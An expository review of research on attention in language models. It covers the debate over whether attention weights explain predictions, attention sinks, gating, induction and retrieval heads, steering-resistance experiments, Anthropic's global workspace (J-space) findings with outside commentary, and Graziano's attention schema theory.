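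Jain and Wallace changed the weights and kept everything else fixed. One method shuffled the weights among the words 100 times. Another searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved a classifier's prediction by no more than 0.01. For example, a model gave a lot of weight to "waste" in a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The search found weights that favoured "was" instead, and the model still rated the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Shuffling changed this rating by a median of 0.006. The main exception was the task of detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words were decisive.

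The original weights may have mattered even if changing them leaves the prediction the same. One of ten complaints in a review could persuade a reader who would have reached the same verdict by attending to another. This doesn't explain the result for "was", which isn't a complaint, but the vector at "was" could already contain the complaint, because a recurrent network mixes information between words before it weights them.

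Jain and Wallace suspected that attention weights in recurrent models were a poor guide to each word's influence because these models mix information between words. Their results support this. For film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and a standard measure of each word's influence was about 0.37 in the recurrent models and about 0.65 in simpler models that processed each word separately. Transformer layers also move information between positions, so their attention weights can be a poor guide for the same reason.

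Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the component that computes them. Finding alternative weights for one text doesn't show that any trained model would produce them. The models also made little use of the weights on some of the tasks. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced a model to weight all words equally, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) on a news classification task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that attention doesn't explain a model's predictions on tasks where the model doesn't need it.

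Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained new models to imitate the original predictions while using weights as different as possible from the originals. The models succeeded, but their weights couldn't differ as much as those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. To test whether either set of weights was useful elsewhere, they transferred both sets to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. The table gives that network's F1 scores.

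| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Type of anaemia | Review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except in the anaemia task, the original weights were much better guides than the alternatives, which did worse than equal weights on both kinds of review. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that these weights provide an explanation of the output, though not the only possible one. Jain and Wallace's warning still holds in a narrower form, since a highlighted word may not be the reason for the prediction.

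These results don't transfer directly to language models, which have hundreds or thousands of heads in many layers. Changing one head's weights may have little effect because other heads carry the same information. Language models' attention weights are also harder to interpret.

### Attention sinks

In many language models, the first token in the text gets the most attention weight, regardless of what it is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that the 4,096th token in Meta's Llama-2-7B often gave more than half of its total weight to the first token, except in the two bottom layers.

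They call such tokens "attention sinks" and attribute them to softmax, which makes the attention weights add up to one. If no token matches a head's query well, the head still has to put that weight somewhere. The first token tends to receive it because every later token can attend to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this explanation. In its experiment, models of up to a billion parameters did not develop sinks when their attention weights did not have to add up to a fixed total.

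A sink can take most of the weight without adding much to the output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) follows earlier analyses in treating the sink's value vector as approximately zero. For example, if a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a first token with value (0, 0), and 0.1 each to two other tokens with values (2, 0) and (0, 2), the output is (0.2, 0.2). Without the first token, softmax gives the other two tokens 0.5 each and the output is (1, 1), so the sink reduces the head's output to a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

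When Xiao and colleagues limited Llama-2-13B to the most recent 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60. The model depended heavily on having tokens in those positions, but it hardly mattered which tokens they were. Removing a token can therefore ruin a model's output even if the model was not using the token's content.

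A sink also partly makes up for softmax's lack of the constant that keeps responses weak in Reynolds and Heeger's model when there is little to see. If the sink's value is zero, it adds to the divisor and nothing to the sum above it. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves an exact version of this for a sink that is a single learned number, b, instead of a token. Adding it to the softmax is equivalent to multiplying all the ordinary weights by

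g = sigmoid(log Σ exp(s) − b)

where the sum covers the scores s of the real tokens, and sigmoid is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the example above, the two ordinary tokens could each have a score of 0 and b could be log 8. Then g is 0.2, which turns their weights of 0.5 into 0.1. The sink changes how much the head contributes but not which of the real tokens it favours.

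### Gated attention

If sinks are a way of keeping heads quiet, they should disappear when heads have a more direct way to do it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's vector. The first token's average share of the weight fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. In one layer it fell from 83 to 4 per cent. They also tried other kinds of gate:

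| Gate | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate for each entry of each head's output | 4.8% |
| One number for each head | 7.3% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| On the values, computed from the earlier tokens | 29.7% |
| Fixed after training, whatever the input | 36.4% |
| Unable to go below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The gates that nearly eliminated the sink were those that could almost shut off an individual head for a particular query. A gate that could only halve a head's output hardly changed the sink. This is good evidence that the weight on the first token had mostly served to switch heads off.

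According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the language model Qwen3.5 uses such gates in the quarter of its layers that use full attention. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) finds that models without gates come to concentrate attention on the first token during training, and that gates greatly reduce this concentration. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that the evidence for gating covers only texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and some models now accept much longer ones.

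Softmax may not fully explain the pull towards the first token. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pull in Mamba, a kind of network without the standard attention operation. But Mamba has no attention weights to measure directly, so the comparison relies on an adapted measure.

Because of sinks, the largest weight is not a reliable sign of the model's focus. Bengio's description of the weights as a "budget of attention" is misleading here, because a head's weights must add up to one even when no input is relevant. Similarly, a person's open eyes have to point somewhere, and someone deep in thought may look at a blank wall without attending to it.

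Gates make the weights look more focused but don't solve this problem. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a gate acts after softmax and leaves softmax unchanged. The weights in a gated head therefore still add up to one, even if the gate is almost shut. A weight of 0.6 on an interesting word means little if the model multiplies the head's output by 0.02. Determining what a head contributes requires the gate and the values as well as the weights.

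### Induction heads

Some heads do select tokens in a way that clearly matters. The best understood are induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how they work. Suppose the text contains A followed by B, then other material, and then A again:

1. In an early layer, one head at each position gives most of its weight to the token just before. At B, this adds information about A, so the vector there encodes both B and the fact that A came before it.
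2. At the second A, a head in a later layer computes a query that matches keys encoding "A came before this".
3. The key at B matches, so B receives most of the weight.
4. The head copies information about B to the current position, which makes B more likely as the next token.

Strictly, only the later head is called an induction head, but it can't do this without the earlier one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B and the second A initially share no information that a query and a key could match. The selection therefore depends on at least two layers in one pass through the network, which is a reason not to treat a single head as what attends.

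Researchers identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice. The score in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) is

I = (1/(N − 1)) Σ a(i, i − N + 1)

where N is the length of the sequence, a(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j, and i runs over the second copy except its last token. If the sequence is A B C D E, the second A is at position 6 and the formula takes its weight on position 2, which is B. A head that always puts all its weight on the right token scores 1.

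The same heads can match patterns as well as identical tokens. Olsson and colleagues tested one head on lines such as "April fish: 0" and "grey bird: 2", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At "January bird", the head gave most weight to "April fish", which has the same pattern, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. About 65 per cent of its weight went to the correct positions.

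Several interventions show that this selection affects what models do. Language models normally get better at predicting a text as they process more of it, but one-layer models improve much less. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include some of the previous token's key, which serves the same function as the earlier head. With this change, one-layer models showed the missing improvement. In small models without feed-forward layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all the improvement. For their largest models, they had only correlational evidence.

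*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the ablations to somewhat larger models, which had to learn artificial token sequences from the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than it had with those heads, but still better than chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

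### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that find information in long texts. They hid a sentence in unrelated material and asked the model about it. One such sentence recommended a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park on a sunny day. As the model answered, they counted how often a head's largest weight was on the token the model was about to produce. A head that did this for nine tokens of a ten-token sentence had a retrieval score of 0.9.

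Only about 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored above 0.1. A head could score highly by putting its weight on the right token while another part of the network supplied the answer. To check whether the heads mattered, Wu and colleagues masked them and tested the models on new hidden sentences. Masking about 50 of the top retrieval heads brought every model's score below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads lowered scores much less.

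The content of the errors is even better evidence than the scores. With some retrieval heads masked, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out Dolores Park, and with all of them masked, it fluently recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. The heads evidently supplied specific information that the rest of the model could not recover. If masking had only damaged the model's ability to produce language, its answers would probably have been garbled.

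Unmasked models also hallucinated at times. In some of these errors, the retrieval heads put most of their weight on the first token. This attention sink is informative because it shows that the heads had retrieved nothing. In other errors, the heads were active but put their weight on the wrong part of the text.

Masking retrieval heads also lowered scores on questions about recent news articles, by 9.2 and 23.1 per cent in two conditions. It impaired reasoning when the model wrote out its steps, but made little difference when the model answered immediately from what it had learned in training. One would expect this if the heads select material from the text and are not needed to recall stored knowledge.

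Later projects use retrieval heads for practical purposes. *DeCoRe* (2024) masks them to make a model hallucinate, then steers the intact model away from similar answers. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) identifies retrieval heads in Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, then trains the models further using outputs from versions with those heads masked. This improved performance on long texts more than the same training with other heads masked.

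### Receiver heads in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, so they can return to their own earlier conclusions. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied this in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences, to difficult mathematics problems. For each head, they calculated how much attention weight each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. In some heads, which they named "receiver heads", a few sentences received far more weight than the rest.

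The heavily weighted sentences mostly stated a plan, expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work, while routine calculations received little weight. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 needs. It first counted four for each digit, giving 20. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal, which later gave 419,430 and the correct answer, 19. After checking its arithmetic, it attributed the discrepancy to leading zeros, which don't count. The receiver heads gave most weight to the sentences that began these calculations or stated their main results.

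To measure how much a sentence mattered, Bogdan and colleagues made the model continue 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. Sentences that received more weight from receiver heads tended to have more influence on later sentences, but the average correlation was only 0.22. They acknowledge that a sentence's position in the solution could also affect these results.

In ablation tests, the receiver heads had a modest causal effect on accuracy. On a separate set of 32 problems, the intact model was right 64.1 per cent of the time. Switching off 128 of its 1,920 heads made no significant difference. With 256 receiver heads switched off, accuracy was 48.8 per cent, compared with 52.7 per cent for the same number of control heads from the same layers. With 512 switched off, the figures were 27.7 and 37.3 per cent. The last difference is statistically significant, but most of the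 drop in accuracy came from losing over a quarter of the heads, regardless of which ones.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention weight on one sentence at a time, in every head, and measured the effect on each later sentence. The results agreed only loosely with those from rewriting the sentence, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Blocking a sentence creates a condition absent from training, so some of the effects may be artifacts of the method.

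This evidence is weaker than the evidence for retrieval heads, but it concerns the model as it generates text, which is a more interesting candidate for the thing that attends. A plan in sentence 13 can influence tokens generated hundreds of passes later. The sentence might express the kind of lasting goal that Wayne Wu's theory requires, or it might be more like a written note that the model uses when something in the current text matches it. The finding that the model returns to the sentence is consistent with both possibilities.

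### Predicting reliance from the weights

If retrieval heads reveal what a model relies on and sinks do not, averaging the weights of all heads is a bad way to find out. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give each head its own coefficient instead. The predicted influence of a passage is

Σ θ(h) · a(h)

where a(h) is the weight that head h gives to the passage while the model writes its answer, and θ(h) is how far that head's weight can be trusted. To learn the coefficients, they delete random parts of many prompts and measure how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. They can then apply the coefficients to new prompts without deleting anything.

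In one example, the model answers a question about the shortest field goal in a report on an American football match. One head gives large weights to the three distances in the report, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while two other heads give large weights to apparently unrelated words. With suitable coefficients, the weights predict the effects of deletions about as well as methods that carry out many deletions for every new prompt. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same idea to predict which regions of an image influence a reasoning model. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, it uses 1,152 weights for each region.

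This largely reconciles the two sides of the 2019 debate. The weights contain information about what a model relies on, but only deletions show which heads to trust. It would be circular to assume that a head's weights measure reliance and then cite them as evidence of what the model relied on.

### Why a head gives weight where it does

Even if a head's weight on a word affects the model's output, the reason for the weight could be uninteresting, such as the word's position. Newer methods break the attention score down into contributions from features, which are directions in the model's vector space that correspond to something recognisable. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) models a head as responding to particular pairs of features, one in each token, and not to many others. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* identifies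 features in language models for categories of meaning and "binding" features that link items in a text, then calculates how much each contributes to a score.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies such an analysis to a single link between two positions. The earlier position's key scored high largely because of features related to large size and to opposites. This explains more than saying that the query and key vectors are similar, because it also predicts which changes to the words should weaken the link.

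These explanations can become unwieldy. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that any feature of the query can interact with any feature of the key, so 100 features on each side allow 10,000 combinations. Some combinations raise the attention score and others lower it, and there may be no short rule that summarises their net effect.

It also notes that the features that attract the weight may differ from those the head passes on. For example, when A appears again in a text where B followed it earlier, an induction head gives weight to B because A came before it, but copies the identity of B. Human attention often works this way too. Someone asked to name the red letter in a display uses its colour to find it and then reports its shape. This difference is therefore no objection to calling the selection attention, but it means that knowing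 what attracted the weight isn't enough to know what the model used.

### From a head's function to a subject

Ablation avoids the circularity that Hommel and colleagues criticise, where the only evidence of attention is the response it is supposed to explain. Wu and colleagues identified retrieval heads on one set of texts and correctly predicted that masking them would cause failures on another.

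The results are also relevant to Mole's requirement that a thinker's answers to related problems come from the same cognitive basis. Masking the same kind of head made models worse at finding a hidden sentence, answering questions about the news and reasoning in steps. These tasks therefore share a way of retrieving information from the text. This meets only part of Mole's requirement, because a model could use the same retrieval mechanism for all three tasks without understanding any of them.

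Ablations that have no effect are harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues point out that if two heads have similar functions, removing one may make little difference even if it contributes to the intact model's output.

The fact that attention weights affect a model's output doesn't show that they are about anything. Induction heads work on random sequences of tokens, which have no subject matter, and their weights affect the output just as they do when the input is a novel. If a vector in the network is about a person, something else has to explain why. Some theories of content appeal to training history.

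These interventions also leave open whether there is a subject that attends. Doctors say that people who can't notice things on their left after brain damage have lost part of their ability to attend, and nobody doubts that there is someone who has lost it. Wu and colleagues similarly describe a model with masked retrieval heads as "blind" to important information. This reasonably describes what the model can no longer do, but the model would make the same errors whether or not there was a subject who missed the information.

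## Tests of whether models control and represent their own focus

People can notice that their mind has wandered while reading and go back, and they can keep a telephone number in mind while looking for a pen. Retrieval heads find the right sentence in a long text, but that doesn't show whether a model could do either of these things. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested abilities closer to these. One group pushed models off their subject and checked whether they came back. The other told models to think of one thing while writing another, and examined their internal states as they wrote.

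### Steering a model off its subject

Activation steering adds a fixed direction to a model's internal vectors while it runs, which pushes its text towards some topic. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, took their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's vectors down into features. They gave five models 38 requests for explanations and boosted an unrelated feature at every token of the answer. For each feature, they looked for the strength at which first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Weaker steering had little effect, and stronger steering produced incoherent text. Another language model scored the answers and marked where a model explicitly started again.

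In one trial, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while they boosted a feature for body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

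Such recoveries are rare, and nearly all of them came from the largest model:

| Model and condition | Answers with a restart | Answers that restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, steered | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, steered and told to get back on track if it strayed | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, steered with 26 features switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Four smaller models, steered | At most 1.2% | Under 1% |

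Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 answers, so the restarts are not just a stylistic habit. The difference between models is harder to interpret because the larger model differs from the others in training as well as size. The judge also counted only explicit restarts, so a model that returned to the question without announcing it would have received no credit.

The instruction made restarts four times as common, but about half of them improved the answer whether or not the model was given the instruction. McKenzie and colleagues point out that it may have prompted the model to monitor its own progress, or may only have made phrases like "wait, that's not right" more likely.

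The researchers found the 26 features by pairing each of the model's normal answers with its own question and then with a different one, and looking for features whose activity differed. Switching these features off removed a quarter of the spontaneous restarts, while switching off random features with similar activity removed none. On 20 new questions, switching off the same 26 features reduced successful recoveries by 30 to 45 per cent, so the effect isn't limited to the questions used to find them.

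This shows that the features contribute to restarting, but three quarters of the restarts happened without them. Roughly half of the features are more active when the answer doesn't match the question and the other half when it does, so McKenzie and colleagues stopped calling them "off-topic detectors".

### What sets off a restart

A model could restart its answer because something in it detects the steering, or because the text it has just processed is off topic, such as a paragraph about body positions in an answer about probability. McKenzie and colleagues separated these explanations by placing the opening of a steered answer at the start of a new one and letting the model continue without steering.

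The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model in the matching comparison. About 95 per cent of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50 per cent under steering. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart. If the model were mainly reacting to a disturbance in its own vectors, steering should increase restarts, although it might also impair the detection mechanism.

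This is real self-correction, but it is more like rereading an email and seeing that it has wandered off topic than like catching one's mind wandering, because the model monitors what it has written. The objection that a feed-forward model cannot have top-down attention therefore does not apply here. The model can restart only while generating text over successive passes, since a single pass has no earlier output of its own to correct.

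Staying on topic after a correction is harder to explain, because the steering continues. Once the model has written a few sentences about probability, those sentences alone might keep it on the subject. For 447 episodes, McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text on a separate relevance scale. Text with nothing before it scored 8.7, text that followed an unsteered on-topic passage of matching length scored 30.4, and the model's own text after a correction scored 54.5.

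Ordinary on-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of a correction might be unusually effective context, or that correcting might engage other internal mechanisms. Selection could also explain part of the difference. They count an episode only if the later attempt scored higher, so the natural corrections may all be successes, while the matched continuations were not selected for quality.

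They also trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on artificial examples of self-correction. It restarted more often, but the share of restarts that helped did not rise. They tried only one training method, and the training did not include steering. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to restart more often without getting better at returning to the task, which is a reason not to use the number of restarts as a measure of control.

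### The global workspace and the Jacobian lens

Restarts are visible only in what a model writes. A person's focus can also change silently, and testing whether a model's can too requires a way to read its internal states. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) based what they looked for on global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory that Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain consists largely of specialised systems that work in parallel without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. The workspace has little room, so contents compete to enter, and attention influences which ones succeed.

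In people, the usual sign that something is in the workspace is that they can report it. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, therefore looked for internal states that make a model more likely to say a given word, either now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from the effect of small changes:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the vector at position t in the layer under study, and h_final(t′) is the vector in the final layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a table, called a Jacobian, of how much each entry of the second vector changes when an entry of the first changes slightly. Averaging over positions and 1,000 texts removes effects peculiar to one context. The lens then turns any vector h from that layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

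lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into scores for the next token, and norm is a rescaling step. If "orange" scores highly, vectors like this one tend to lead the model to say "orange" at some point, even if it is about to say something else.

Each token has its own direction in each layer. The J-space is the set of vectors made by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the internal vectors. Its contents are interpretable only from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end, when they come to mainly reflect the next token.

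The lens looks for directions that promote words, so those directions would be expected to affect the model's output. A better test is whether representations found without the lens have the same effect. Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept independently of the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. They then told the model to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and replaced one part of that item's vector with the corresponding part of another's. Replacing the inside part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside part, although the outside part contained about 93 per cent of the vector's variance.

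### Holding a concept in mind on request

In the test most like controlling one's attention, the model had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange" across several layers, and words such as "thinking" and "imagery" also appeared. When the task was instead to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the model wrote the same sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

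Without any instruction, the target words almost never appeared. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents the result under the heading that Claude can control its J-space on request. But in a more demanding comparison in an appendix to the full article, merely mentioning the concept in the prompt put it into the J-space almost as often as an instruction to focus on it did. Most of the effect could therefore be priming, as when people who hear the word "lemon" can't help thinking of one.

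Instructions to ignore a concept are better evidence. In every model, the concept appeared much less often when the prompt described it as irrelevant to the task than when the prompt merely mentioned it. Priming by the word alone would not explain this reduction. The effect depends heavily on the wording, however, since forbidding the model to think about the concept hardly reduced its presence. People have similar trouble when told not to think of a white bear.

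Gurnee and colleagues also kept a passage the same and changed the question before it. In one passage, the next word had to be in the past tense. When they asked only what came next, "past" never appeared in the lens, although the model predicted a word in the correct tense. When they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model processed the same words.

They did the same with the length of a line of text. A model needs to keep track of length to know where to break lines, but number words were almost absent from the J-space when the model only had to continue the passage. Number words appeared when the model had to report the length, and even more often when it had to give the first letter of the number. In one case, replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the reported length from 46 to 65, but the model still broke the line in the same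 place.

This is a good example of selection by task. The model has the information either way, and the question determines whether it becomes available for a new use. It also resembles Watzl's description of attention as rearranging the mind's contents without changing them. When the prompt told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens. A separate measure of how the model encoded the code, with the J-space removed, stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Inputs that really had the imagined properties moved such measures by three to six standard deviations.

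Two simultaneous tasks can interfere with each other. The model kept citrus fruits and farm animals active at the same token about as often as chance would predict. But when a concept was present at a token, the answer to a sum was also present there only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent in a control. The model's success rate at getting the answer into the J-space at some point in the sentence fell from 95 to 72 per cent. People also do worse when they divide their attention, and often lose more than the model did.

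### From a spider to an ant

A concept could appear in the lens without affecting what the model does. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped pairs of concepts. They measured how far a vector pointed in each concept's direction, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the vector unchanged. If the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0, 1, 0), and the model's vector is (3, 0.5, 2), the swap changes the vector to (0.5, 3, 2).

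The prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model normally answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the swap from "spider" to "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

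The model seems to use the animal to find the number, because swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the direction for "ant" already contains some of the direction for "6".

To learn what the J-space as a whole is needed for, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at every position, excluding those for words the model was likely to produce next. The strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. Performance barely fell on judging whether a review was positive, answering multiple-choice questions and copying an answer out of a passage. Mathematics problems were also much less affected when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the written steps then served the same function as the J-space.

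A similar contrast appears within a single passage. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model misidentified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

The J-space therefore seems to matter more for tasks that people would have to think about than for practised ones. In a related test, a sentence hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to answer "France" when it had to name a different one. This is relevant to Jennings's view that a subject directs its own mind, because something in the model overrides the dominant response, though the test doesn't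 show that a subject does this.

### Whether attention heads exercise this control

These results are about the vectors in the model, and we could learn more from them about the attention operation if attention heads determined what enters the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues find a different connection between heads and the J-space. They selected the top 1 per cent of heads in the relevant layers, based on how strongly the heads pass J-space directions from one position to another and how well they preserve them.

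In the most affected layers, only 67 per cent of the top words in the lens remained after the researchers switched off these "broadcast heads", compared with 86 per cent after they switched off the same number of random heads. In another experiment, they injected a concept into the model's vectors while it processed the question, and asked it to report any injected thought. Switching off the broadcast heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent, while switching off the random heads did not reduce it. In ordinary text, switching off the broadcast heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5 per cent of positions.

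Some heads therefore carry J-space contents, and the model needs them to report a concept that entered at an earlier position. This does not show that the heads select those contents, because the test used to identify them measured only what they pass on, not how their attention weights are set. In a separate analysis, J-space directions were also more closely aligned with the matrices that move information than with the query and key matrices. Gurnee and colleagues write that "some analog of attentional selection" seems to be operating, but that they have not identified its mechanism.

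In global workspace theory, attention helps determine which contents enter the workspace. Finding "orange" in the J-space is therefore evidence of what was selected, but not of how. The feed-forward layers could be responsible, or many attention heads together, and there may be no single mechanism.

### How much of a workspace it is

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They had proposed two tests for a conscious machine: whether it can make selected information available for any use, and whether it monitors itself. They think the J-space clearly passes the first test, and they find early signs of self-monitoring.

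Dehaene and Naccache question how closely the J-space matches the brain's workspace. In people, a stimulus that becomes conscious triggers a sudden, self-amplifying burst of activity, which they call ignition. It is all or nothing, even when the stimulus is at the threshold. They suggested looking for ignition in the model, so Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the vectors changed smoothly with the proportions. From about a third of the way through the model, they settled near one country or the other. This looks like ignition, but Dehaene and Naccache still consider ignition not fully demonstrated.

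Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active concepts was a lot, since human working memory typically holds three or four items. But several of those words can describe one idea. When a model processed a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer. The most important difference for attention is that loops between brain areas keep the brain's workspace active, while a Transformer only reacts to input, so nothing in it can wander between prompts. Dehaene and Naccache accept that successive layers and tokens may partly make up for the lack of such loops.

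Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long are more cautious in their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They accept that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and use in reasoning, but they are not convinced that these form a single stream, in which the current contents affect everything that enters next. Some might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with stories, with little connection between them.

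On this view, the lens could make the J-space look more unified than it is. The lens selects directions with a large influence on future words, so it is less surprising that they are influential in other ways too. Butlin and colleagues similarly point out that the broadcast heads' scores are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space. They would be more impressed by heads that carried nearly all of it faithfully.

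The lens is also limited to concepts that the model can express in one token, so "blackmail" shows up only as "black". Nor does it show how concepts relate to each other. If "dog", "man" and "bite" are all active, the lens can't show who bites whom. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Their swaps also often failed when the original concept was only weakly present, and none of the swaps involving number words worked at normal strength.

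Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models, which outsiders can't inspect. But Anthropic has released code for the method, and in the collection, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of language models, replicates some of the findings on an openly available model.

### Graziano's attention schema

A system could control its attention without representing that it does so. According to the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain uses a simplified model of its own attention, much as it uses a simplified model of the arm's position and movement to move the arm. The model of attention leaves out neurons and competing signals, and describes attention roughly as a mind taking hold of things. Graziano thinks that when people say they are aware of something, they are reporting what this model contains.

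The theory makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that a model of attention helps a system control its attention. The second is that this model explains why people believe they have conscious experience. Only the first bears directly on whether a machine controls its focus, and researchers have tested it by building models of attention into artificial agents.

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The Attention Schema Theory in a Neural Network Agent*, trained an agent to catch a falling ball in a noisy image. The agent could move a small spotlight that removed the noise wherever it pointed. One version also received a display of the spotlight's position, which served as its attention schema, and this version learned to follow the ball and catch it. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed the schema after training. Agents that never had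 a schema learned badly, even though the image contained enough information to work out where the spotlight was.

This supports the engineering claim, but in a small world where the benefit is easy to understand, since it's hard to steer a spotlight without knowing where it is. The designers also supplied the schema, so the experiment could not show that a system would develop one on its own. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues examined this in *Computational Characterization of the Role of an Attention Schema in Controlling Visuospatial Attention* (2024) by giving a similar agent spare resources that it could use in any way. The agent learned to use them to track its own attention, which helped most when it was otherwise uncertain where its attention was.

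In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Farrell, Ziman and Graziano used networks with the attention operation itself. Networks with an added schema were better at classifying the attention of other networks, and their own attention was easier for others to classify. Pairs of them also did better at a cooperative task. The schema modelled a pattern of attention weights, so it was a model of attention only if those weights are attention.

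A schema can help these agents, but that doesn't show that language models have one. Piefke and colleagues' result gives some reason to expect that a standard Transformer might do without one. Its attention heads compute their weights afresh from the current vectors instead of moving a spotlight from its last position, so the model may have little to keep track of.

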